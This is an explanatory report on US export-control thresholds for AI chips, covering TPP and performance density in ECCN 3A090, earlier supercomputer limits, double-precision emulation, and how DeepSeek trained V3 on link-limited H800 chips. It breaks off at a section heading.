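# Hardware thresholds in AI export controls and the capabilities they are meant to restrict

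## How chip thresholds are written and what they are meant to restrict

Export controls are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge out of a country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for products that have both civilian and military uses. It publishes a list of controlled products and gives each class a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An exporter finds the entry that fits a product, and the entry determines which destinations require a licence.

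Since October 2022 the list has included ECCN 3A090, an entry for the advanced chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. The entry defines these chips by a set of numerical thresholds, chiefly for arithmetic speed. Selling a chip to China requires a licence if it exceeds the thresholds, and usually does not otherwise. American officials want to keep China from gaining certain military abilities. Those abilities are hard to measure, so officials use chip speed, which is easy to measure, as a proxy. The cases below examine how closely chip speed tracks those abilities.

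### The terms

An AI model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. During training, computers process huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions. A company trains a large model over weeks or months on thousands of chips working together, then pays for inference as long as anyone uses the model.

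Both activities consist mostly of multiplications and additions. Engineers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one multiplication or addition of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, which for current chips is conveniently stated in trillions.

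Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to hold each number it works on. A 64-bit number has about sixteen significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number has about three. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but AI models can use shorter ones. 16-bit arithmetic runs faster than 32-bit arithmetic, takes up less of the chip and needs half the memory (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

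Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. If it is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. Interconnect bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can exchange with other chips. Too little of it slows a large group of chips whenever one chip needs another's results, which happens constantly in training.

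### Total processing performance

BIS expresses arithmetic speed as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum, so the formula includes a factor of 2 to count both operations. Multiplying by bit length puts chips of different precision on one scale. If a chip handles 8-bit numbers at exactly twice its 16-bit speed, its TPP is the same at either length, and its designer gains nothing under the rule by switching to shorter numbers. If TPP differs between bit lengths, the rule uses the highest value.

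The formula counts only dense operations, in which the chip processes every number it receives, including zeros. Some chips can skip zeros when at least two numbers in each group of four are zero, which doubles their speed. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, often advertises this doubled speed, but using it in the formula gives twice the correct TPP.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, serves as an example. It performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. (Since the 989 already includes the factor of two, multiplying it by 16 gives the same answer.)

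A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the measure in October 2023 to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with a larger number of smaller chips that together matched a restricted one. Suppose a manufacturer divided the H100's circuitry among four chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, under a limit of 4,800, and the four together could do the arithmetic of the original. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4. To lower the density without losing speed, the designer has to use more silicon, which raises the cost.

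### The tiers of 3A090

The entry has two tiers for processors. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets either of the two conditions listed for it.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

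In 16-bit arithmetic, a TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second, 2,400 to 150 trillion, and 1,600 to 100 trillion. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

A designer who wants to keep a data-centre chip outside the table can ignore performance density if the chip's TPP is below 1,600. Just under a TPP of 2,400, the density must stay below 3.2, which requires about 750 square millimetres of silicon. Such a chip would be nearly the size of an H100 but have 15 per cent of its TPP. From 2,400 upwards, the density must stay below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 square millimetres. The practical ceiling for an unlicensed data-centre chip is therefore close to 2,400, half the headline threshold of 4,800.

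The licensing rules differ by tier. In 2023, BIS adopted a presumption of denial for data-centre chips in 3A090.a going to China, Macau and the other destinations under a US arms embargo, so officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them good reason to grant it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed this in January for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which officials now judge case by case. The 2023 rule is milder for chips in 3A090.b. The exporter notifies BIS and, if BIS does not object within 25 days, may ship without a licence, except to military users. The same procedure covers gaming chips and other consumer products fast enough to reach 4,800.

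3A090 does not cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. BIS said it wanted this exclusion to keep the tiers from covering more and more ordinary chips as technology improved. As a result, two chips with identical arithmetic performance, one in a server and the other in a car, can have different legal status. The difference depends on the maker's intentions and sales material, which nobody can determine by testing the chip.

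### The rules from 2022 to 2026

| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Created 3A090, with a speed limit equal to a TPP of 4,800 and a limit on chip-to-chip links |
| 17 October 2023 | Dropped the limit on links; added performance density and the present tiers |
| 4 April 2024 | Corrected and clarified the 2023 rules |
| 2 December 2024 | Extended 3A090 to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used with AI processors |
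| 15 January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of chips and a control on model weights |
| 16 January 2025 | Required more checks by the factories that make chips for other firms |
| 13 May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 15 January 2026 | Opened case-by-case review for some chips in 3A090.a |
| 9 April 2026 | Postponed a deadline in the rules for chip factories |
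| 31 May 2026 | Confirmed that foreign units of Chinese-headquartered firms still need licences |
| 19 November 2026 | Restricted chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to such firms; repealed the AI Diffusion Rule |

Most of these steps changed which other products need a licence, which buyers need one, or how officials review applications. The background section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) traces the series up to the memory controls. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) covers the AI Diffusion Rule and its repeal. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the May 2026 guidance settled a doubt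 that the rule's suspension had created.

The November 2026 rule appears to have left the numbers in 3A090 alone. In the summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS lists the restriction on rented computing, licence requirements for five more countries, stricter presumptions for chip factories and the repeal, but no new value for TPP or density. Morrison Foerster list none either. (The text has "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules had "AI"; an executive order changed the term.)

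If so, the threshold of 4,800 has not changed in four years. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years up to 2025. At that rate, the fastest chips become seven times as fast in four years. A fixed threshold therefore helps a government that wants to hold a rival back, because the restriction tightens without being amended. But it also comes to cover chips that are far behind the frontier.

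### The stated aims

In the preamble to the October 2023 rule, BIS said it had learned that some chips not restricted by the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. It was concerned that such chips could train "frontier AI models that have the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications". Its examples include "unmanned intelligent combat systems", "automatic target recognition", autopiloting, "precise guidance for hypersonic platforms" (craft that fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and "cyber attacks". BIS also mentions better design of weapons of mass destruction and faster, more accurate military planning.

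*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release that accompanied the rule, adds radar, jamming, signals intelligence and facial recognition surveillance to the list. In the December 2024 rule, BIS wrote that advanced AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. By November 2026 it was also citing the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation", and it named running advanced models as a concern, as well as training them.

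These capabilities may need very different hardware. Software that helps a general staff plan a campaign may well need a large model in a data centre, whereas a missile has to steer with whatever computer it carries. In the 2023 preamble, BIS also gave a broader aim, which was to hinder China's effort to surpass the military capability of the United States and its allies. A control could fail to deny China target recognition, for example, and still serve that aim by slowing Chinese AI as a whole. Critics often disagree about the thresholds because some judge them by whether they deny China specific capabilities and others by whether they preserve the overall military lead.

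### Why officials use a proxy

Chips are easier to control than AI capabilities because they are physical goods. Companies make them in known factories and publish their speed on specification sheets, and customs officers can count and stop shipments. An AI capability may consist of software that anyone can copy in seconds, and a foreign laboratory may have it for years before an outsider finds out.

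BIS could base its restrictions on the buyer and the purpose rather than the chip, and for some transactions it does. But such rules depend largely on what the exporter knows or can find out, and the same H100 can train a translation system or a targeting system. BIS also distrusts the distinction between civilian and military buyers in China because of Military-Civil Fusion, a national strategy that BIS describes in its December 2024 rule as an effort to remove the barriers between civilian research and the military. Screening out military buyers is less effective if civilian buyers may pass on what they build.

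A numerical threshold is also easier for exporters to follow. Companies commenting on the 2022 rule told BIS that a chip's speed could be calculated in several ways, and BIS responded in October 2023 by defining TPP. Exporters can now settle most questions with a simple calculation from a chip's specification sheet. The drawback is that designers can also use a published threshold to make chips that stay just within it. Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits with the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the same as the restricted chips, but with slower links and, in the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic.

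### From the number to the ability

A threshold on chip speed restricts a dangerous ability only by way of four steps:

1. from the speed on the specification sheet to useful speed on a task;
2. from one chip to total computing power;
3. from total computing power to a model's general ability;
4. from general ability to a particular dangerous one.

Each of the following cases tests one or more of these steps. A step can also be only partly true. For example, the control still partly restricts a rival who needs three times as many chips for the same result, because the extra chips require money, electricity and time.

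The speed on the specification sheet is a theoretical peak. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia's figures assume a boosted clock rate, which a chip can sustain only for a limited time before it runs too hot. For AI, the supply of data matters more. Memory bandwidth took more than three years to double, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, so the arithmetic units have become steadily harder to keep supplied with data. On a task that moves a lot of data and does little arithmetic with it, a chip with half the TPP and the same memory bandwidth may finish just as soon. Neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b contains a figure for memory bandwidth.

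Total computing power depends on more than the chip:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × time

A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak for thirty days perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Slower chips can reach the same total if the buyer has more of them or waits longer, as long as the links between them can carry the traffic. The buyer may also find fast chips elsewhere. BIS reported in 2023 that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. Renting was mostly lawful. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS ruled in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its regulations. Chinese factories were less help. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the production capacity of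 companies like Huawei at 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025.

Developers who use more computing power for training generally get more capable models. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute recent progress to better algorithms and larger datasets as well as hardware, and chip thresholds don't restrict either of those. A laboratory that learns to train the same model with half the operations gains as much as if it had doubled its stock of chips. Anyone who downloads the published weights of a finished model gets its abilities without training it.

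The link between general ability and a particular danger probably varies most from one item on BIS's list to the next. The link looks close for cyberattack, because a model that writes better software will tend to write better attack software too. It looks much weaker for target recognition, where a small model trained on pictures of vehicles may be enough, even with almost no general ability. Such a model may run on a computer inside a drone, and 3A090 does not apply to that computer's chip if the chip has a TPP below 4,800 and its maker does not design or market it for data centres.

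## Supercomputers: older performance limits and the need for double precision

Export controls based on computer speed predate AI chips. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly, using a list of about ten named machines. American manufacturers found the licensing decisions arbitrary because the government had not published the terms. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a speed limit, and the White House tied it to the development of nuclear weapons and missiles. President Bush later added code-breaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce Department, recounts this history and proposes a method for setting the limit.

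### Composite Theoretical Performance

The limit used a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP takes a processor's peak rate of operations and multiplies it by a factor for the length of the numbers:

L = 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96)

The factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. In TPP, the measure used for AI chips today, a 16-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 64-bit one. For a machine with several processors, the formula combines their ratings into a total smaller than their sum. An exporter could calculate the result from the hardware alone, without running a program.

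The limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 1,500 in 1994. By then, the rules classed the makers of engineers' desktop workstations as supercomputer companies.

### Matching machines to weapons

Goodman and colleagues argued that a speed limit makes sense only if three premises hold:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need fast computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientists and armed forces to make use of the results.
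3. The computers have features that make control practical.

The study used these to derive a lower and an upper bound for the limit. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot keep from a determined buyer, either because manufacturers sell it widely or because the buyer's own country makes one as fast. The study assumed that most machines reach this point two years after they go on sale. It put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

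The upper bound depends on military applications. The analyst finds the minimum computer speed at which each application is useful, discards those that need less than the lower bound, and sets the limit just under the lowest speed that remains. The speed an application needs tends to fall as programmers find better methods, while the speed of freely available computers rises, so the controls eventually can't restrict it.

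The researchers had about three months. They reviewed some 700 Defense Department applications, mostly through a database, and interviewed the engineers on a small fraction of them. The table gives some of the results, in MTOPS.

| Application | Slowest adequate machine | Machine in use |
|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft design | 0.8 | 189 |
| F-22 fighter design | about 189 | 958 |
| Joint strike aircraft design | 3,485 | 4,864 |
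| Shipboard infrared tracking of cruise missiles | about 7,400 | 8,980 (development) |
| Detailed military weather forecasts | over 10,000 | 10,625 |
| Automatic target recognition (development) | 20,000 | 24,000 or more |
| Reducing submarine noise in shallow water | 21,125 | 21,125 |

Lockheed designed the F-117A on a mainframe more than 200 times as fast as its own specialists thought necessary. Without the interviews, an analyst who looked only at that machine would have wrongly concluded that a limit of 100 MTOPS could stop a rival from designing such an aircraft. According to the study, advanced composite materials were a much greater obstacle than computing for the countries of concern.

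The traditional reasons for the controls proved weak. The designers of the first nuclear weapons had only mechanical calculators, and by 1995 a personal computer was more than enough for a basic design. More advanced weapons needed at least 1,500 MTOPS, which was already below the lower bound, and data from test explosions. Without that data, no computer then available was likely to be enough. The controls could no longer restrict code-breaking either, because a search through possible keys is easy to divide among many ordinary computers.

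About two thirds of the research and development applications with usable data could run on machines below the lower bound. Among the rest, one group needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS and another at least about 10,000, so a limit of up to 7,000 would give up little that export controls could still restrict. In January 1996 the government set the limit at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers in fifty countries, including China and Russia.

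The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, later criticised the evidence behind this decision. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objected that the study offered no empirical support for calling machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable. For example, the study's estimates of the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. It also covered only American uses of fast computers, although its sponsors had asked what other countries could do with them. The study's principal author replied that the government did not collect such data systematically. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when their own study considered machines of twice that speed uncontrollable.

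The second gap seems more serious. The upper bound is based on the judgement of American engineers who had American programs and test data. A foreign team without those programs and data might need a faster machine, or might find a better method and manage with a slower one.

### Clusters and consumer processors

A buyer can get around a limit on single machines by connecting many small ones into a cluster. In the mid-1990s this worked poorly for some tasks. Goodman and colleagues cite a weather model that ran on up to sixteen workstations of roughly 40 MTOPS each, linked by an ordinary office network. Together they had more theoretical speed than one 500-MTOPS Cray processor, but they took four times as long. The workstations had to exchange data constantly, and adding more than eight helped little.

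Clusters soon improved. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), builders using readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit for China and Russia was 28,000. Clustering added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the computers. The limit therefore no longer determined how much computing power a country could assemble, although clusters still had drawbacks. They reached at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines and took a lot of skilled labour to run, and some problems could not be divided among their computers at all.

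Meanwhile, single desktop processors were passing the 2,000-MTOPS limit for military buyers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists two that had done so by October 1999: Motorola's G4, at 2,469 MTOPS, and AMD's Athlon, at 2,130.

The government responded by raising the limits to allow for upcoming products. In July 1999 it set the civilian limit at 12,300 MTOPS because it expected a computer with eight Intel processors to reach 12,251 the following year. The limit of 28,000, announced in August 2000, allowed for an expected machine of 26,000. The government was no longer using the upper bound to set the limits. The White House accepted that computers of every speed had significant military uses, and it justified the increases by saying that the machines were widely available.

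GAO was not convinced that all of these machines were beyond control. Industry forecasts put sales of eight-processor computers at under 200,000 in 2000, mostly in the United States and allied countries, and customers had to go back to the manufacturer to add processors. GAO also noted that the August 2000 justification covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications that had run on machines up to the new limit. The 172 came from a follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. It judged the controls still viable but "much weaker than in the past", and found it hard to name applications that met all three premises.

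The MTOPS measure was also losing support. In its 2000 report, GAO called it outdated and invalid, and government experts and computer manufacturers agreed. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out the time needed to fetch data from memory and the speed of internal connections. In 1997, a group of specialists had already found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. The Commerce Department's technical advisers considered counting processors, measuring power use or running a standard test program, but none of these would have dealt with clusters. Defense Department officials were discussing a limit on memory bandwidth, to cover the few hundred traditional supercomputers sold each year for problems that clusters could not handle.

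According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the limit for China and Russia had risen from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS by January 2002. The new limit was nearly a thousand times the 1991 figure, whereas the limit on AI chips has not changed.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), following an agreement among members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control group. APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, according to Law Insider's *adjusted peak performance definition*. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, or one trillion adjusted operations per second. The adjustment multiplies speed by 0.9 for vector processors, the type in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3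 for all others.

The weighting gives a cluster of ordinary processors a lower rating than a traditional supercomputer with the same peak speed. APP counts only 64-bit operations, which ties the measure to scientific simulation. A 16-bit operation counted for half of a 64-bit one under CTP but counts for nothing under APP. BIS still uses APP for whole computers, alongside the TPP limits for AI chips.

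### Why simulation uses 64-bit numbers

A simulation of an explosion or an airflow divides space into small cells and time into short steps, and calculates each step from the one before, so rounding errors can accumulate. In the common 16-bit format, for instance, the numbers nearest to 2,000 are 1,999 and 2,001, so a computer that adds 0.4 to 2,000 rounds the result back to 2,000. After a thousand such additions, it still has 2,000, while the correct answer is 2,400. With 64-bit numbers, also called double precision, the error would be far too small to notice. Neural networks tolerate coarse rounding much better, because a small error in one weight usually has little effect on the output.

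The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so a designer can fit many 8-bit multipliers in the space of one 64-bit multiplier. AI companies buy most of the chips, so Nvidia has used the space for the smaller multipliers that suit AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top data-centre chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since.

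The table compares Nvidia's H100, H20 (a version for China that stays within the export limits) and B300 (a Blackwell chip from 2025). The speeds are theoretical peaks.

| Chip | TPP | 64-bit operations per second, in trillions |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 67 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 1 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | about 1.2 |

The B300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues report a speed of 14,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 56,000 (14,000 × 4). From the H100 to the B300, TPP increased by a factor of 3.5, while 64-bit speed fell by about 98 per cent. The B300 far exceeds the limit for AI chips but is hardly faster than the H20 at double-precision work.

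The H100 exceeds the TPP limit of 4,800 only because of its speed on shorter numbers. Its 64-bit speed alone would give it a TPP of 67 × 64, or about 4,300. A manufacturer could design a large simulation chip with more than half the H100's 64-bit speed and keep its TPP under 2,400, if the chip was no better at shorter numbers. TPP is therefore a poor guide to a chip's value for traditional weapons simulation.

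It is less clear how much this matters for weapons. A CTP rating is roughly a count of 64-bit operations, so the H20's one trillion per second is equivalent to about a million MTOPS. That is more than forty times the rating of the fastest machine in the 1995 table, so one weak chip now has the raw speed for many of those applications. Today's simulations are larger, but their results still depend on data. According to a 1998 Energy Department study summarised by GAO, test data mattered even more than computers to a nuclear weapons programme, and fast computers would help China's programme the most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests.

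### The rule for supercomputers

The October 2022 rules also set a limit for whole installations. They define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and a space of that size holds about 400 large equipment racks. An exporter who knows that a chip will go into such a machine in China needs a licence, even if the chip itself is below the limits in 3A090.

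About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits, a total that would take 100,000 H20s. But an H20 performs about 44 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, so about 4,500 of them reach the 32-bit limit of 200 petaflops. Chips with weak 64-bit arithmetic therefore reach the 32-bit limit first. The definition sets no limit for 16 bits or fewer, the lengths that matter most for AI.

### Emulating double precision

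Software can also build 64-bit results out of low-precision operations. The best-known method is the Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. It applies to matrix multiplication, in which a computer multiplies and adds whole tables of numbers, and it resembles long multiplication by hand:

1. The program puts the numbers in each row or column on a common scale and cuts their 53 significant bits into eight slices of up to seven bits.
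2. The chip's 8-bit units multiply slices of one table by slices of the other. The products are whole numbers, so the chip can add them up without rounding.
3. The program shifts each partial result to its proper place and adds them all together.

Splitting each matrix into eight slices gives 64 pairs of slices to multiply, but 28 of these affect only digits beyond the required precision. The other 36 matrix multiplications together replace a single 64-bit one. A newer version uses remainders instead of slices. It calculates the remainders of the answer after division by about fifteen small numbers, which takes about fifteen matrix multiplications, and then reconstructs the answer from them.

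A chip's 8-bit speed is its TPP divided by eight, if the 8-bit units determine its TPP. For the H20, that is about 296 trillion operations per second. Dividing by 36 or by 15 gives roughly 8 to 20 trillion emulated 64-bit operations per second, compared with 1 trillion in hardware. For the H100, the same calculation gives 55 to 130 trillion, compared with 67 trillion in hardware. These are upper limits, because splitting the numbers into slices and recombining the results also takes time. Chips that are fast only with 8-bit floating-point numbers need more slices, because that format has fewer significant digits.

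On this estimate, the H100's advantage over the H20 in double-precision matrix work shrinks from a factor of 67 to about 7, which is also the ratio of their TPPs. Emulation makes TPP a better guide to simulation performance, so a limit on AI chips begins to restrict some scientific computing as well. It also creates a problem for the definition of a supercomputer, which has no provision for emulation. If emulated operations counted towards the 64-bit figure, between 5,000 and 12,500 H20s would reach 100 petaflops, instead of 100,000.

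Emulation helps only programs that spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. Many fluid simulations do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so memory limits their performance, and emulation does not make memory larger or faster. Goodman and colleagues observed in 1995 that memory size often mattered more than processor speed for such work.

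## The H800: a limit on chip-to-chip links and the training of DeepSeek-V3

The workstation clusters of the 1990s were often slow because their computers exchanged data over slow links. Slow links also hold back AI training, and BIS tried to exploit this when it created 3A090 in October 2022. The original entry covered a chip only if its arithmetic speed was equivalent to a TPP of 4,800 or more and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the 600 GB/s was a total for all the chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, excluding its connections to memory.

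A chip that stayed below either limit was outside the entry. A manufacturer could therefore choose which limit to stay below, and Nvidia chose the one on chip-to-chip links.

### Why links matter in training

A large model does not fit on one chip. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes, while an H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also needs memory for a lot of other data. Developers therefore divide the work across many chips, which they can do in several ways.

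In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups average their adjustments to the weights. In pipeline parallelism, the chips hold successive layers of the model, and each passes its output to the next. Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication among several chips, which have to combine their partial results in every layer before any can continue. This requires very fast links, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where Nvidia's NVLink typically connects eight chips. Servers exchange data over a slower network, often InfiniBand.

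If chips spend as long exchanging data as calculating, and cannot do both at once, half of their computing capacity goes unused. A limit on chip-to-chip links could therefore make a chip much less useful in a large training cluster without affecting work that fits on a single chip.

### The A800 and H800

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips, both directions |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 600 GB/s |
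| A800 (version for China) | 4,992 | 400 GB/s |
| H100 (2022) | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s |
| H800 (version for China) | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s |

BIS had set both limits just low enough to cover the A100, the older of Nvidia's two leading data-centre chips. The A800 and H800 have the same TPP as the A100 and H100. The 600 GB/s bandwidth limit also counted the H800's connection to the rest of the server, which adds about 128 GB/s to the 400 GB/s of its chip-to-chip links, for a total of about 528 GB/s.

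The cut affected only the links inside a server. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe the H800 servers of their employer, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. NVLink on the H800 carries 200 GB/s in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. To make up for the slower links, every server had eight 50 GB/s InfiniBand cards, one per chip. H100 servers commonly have the same cards, so the network between DeepSeek's servers, the slowest part of a large cluster, was as fast as an American company's.

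### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek (2024) reports training V3, a large language model with a mixture-of-experts design, on 2,048 H800s. Each layer after the first three contains 256 small networks called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token (a word or part of a word). One additional expert in each of these layers processes every token. As a result, the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token.

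This saves a lot of arithmetic but creates traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so at each layer a token's data had to travel to the chips that held its experts and back. The exchange would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this in several ways.

DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, each of which held 32 of a layer's experts. The program scored all the experts for the token, added up the two best scores on each server, kept the four servers with the highest totals and chose the eight best experts from those servers. A token crossed the network only once for each server, and NVLink then carried it to the chips that held the chosen experts. In the worst case, where a token's eight experts would otherwise have been on eight different servers, the limit halved the network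 traffic.

NVLink was 3.2 times as fast as the network between servers, so it could deliver a token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without causing delay. DeepSeek calculated that V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token, instead of eight, with the same communication overhead. NVLink still had spare capacity for this traffic even though Nvidia had slowed it to satisfy the rule. The bottleneck was the network between servers, which the limit had not affected.

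The engineers also arranged for the chips to communicate and calculate at the same time. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds small batches of text into both ends of a 16-stage pipeline and pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so that a chip can calculate for one batch while the other's data is in transit. Nearly all communication therefore took place during calculation, but it used 20 of each H800's 132 processor blocks. The chips also spent about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step waiting for work from the pipeline.

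Most of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, which the H800 processes at twice its 16-bit speed. Tokens sent to the experts also took up half as many bytes. But 8-bit numbers are less precise. A single very large value can force a coarse scale on the numbers around it, so DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale. The chip's 8-bit units also keep only about 14 bits when they add up products, which led to errors of nearly 2 per cent in a test with sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek's program therefore moved the running total to more precise 32-bit registers after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of a 16-bit run's.

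A developer who learns to train with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many useful operations from a chip without changing its TPP.

Finally, DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism during training because the H800's links made it inefficient. To fit the model in memory without it, the engineers recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them.

### The training compute

The usual estimate of training compute multiplies the number of active weights by the number of tokens and by six. For each token, every active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and about twice as many in the backward pass. V3 has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

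6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Zhao and colleagues give 250 billion operations per token, for a total of 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Their figure is higher than the simple formula's because it includes the operations that compare tokens with one another.

The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. Extending the length of text that V3 could handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and fine-tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. This figure became famous, but DeepSeek left out the cost of its earlier research and trial runs.

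These figures, which some commentators doubted, are consistent with each other. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion useful operations per second on each chip, which over 2.664 million chip-hours again gives 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and 2.5 million chip-hours. The final run could therefore have used the number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported, although this does not show how many other chips the company had.

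### What the slower links cost

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that performs similarly or slightly worse. Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama, 11 times the number of H800 hours DeepSeek used for V3. Most of the difference comes from the models' designs. Llama uses all of its weights for every token, which takes 2,448 billion operations, nearly ten times as many as V3 needs. Both companies trained on similar amounts of text, so an H800 in DeepSeek's cluster did at least as much useful arithmetic per hour as an H100 in Meta's.

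The comparison makes the H800 look somewhat better than it is, because DeepSeek also benefited from 8-bit arithmetic. Nobody has published the same training run on H100s, so it remains uncertain how much the slower links hindered training. The 20 processor blocks that DeepSeek set aside on each chip for communication give a rough indication. Even if faster links had freed all of them, each chip would have had only 18 per cent more blocks for calculation, and an H100 cluster would have needed some of them for its own network traffic. DeepSeek also had to do more engineering work and accept restrictions on the model's design. The slower links would probably have been a greater handicap for a company training a model like Llama, with heavy use of tensor parallelism.

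Despite the H800's limited chip-to-chip links, DeepSeek trained a model close to the best of its time. In the company's own tests, V3 outperformed other models with published weights and was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024. It was behind both on factual questions in English and slightly behind Claude on engineering tasks.

### The case for futility

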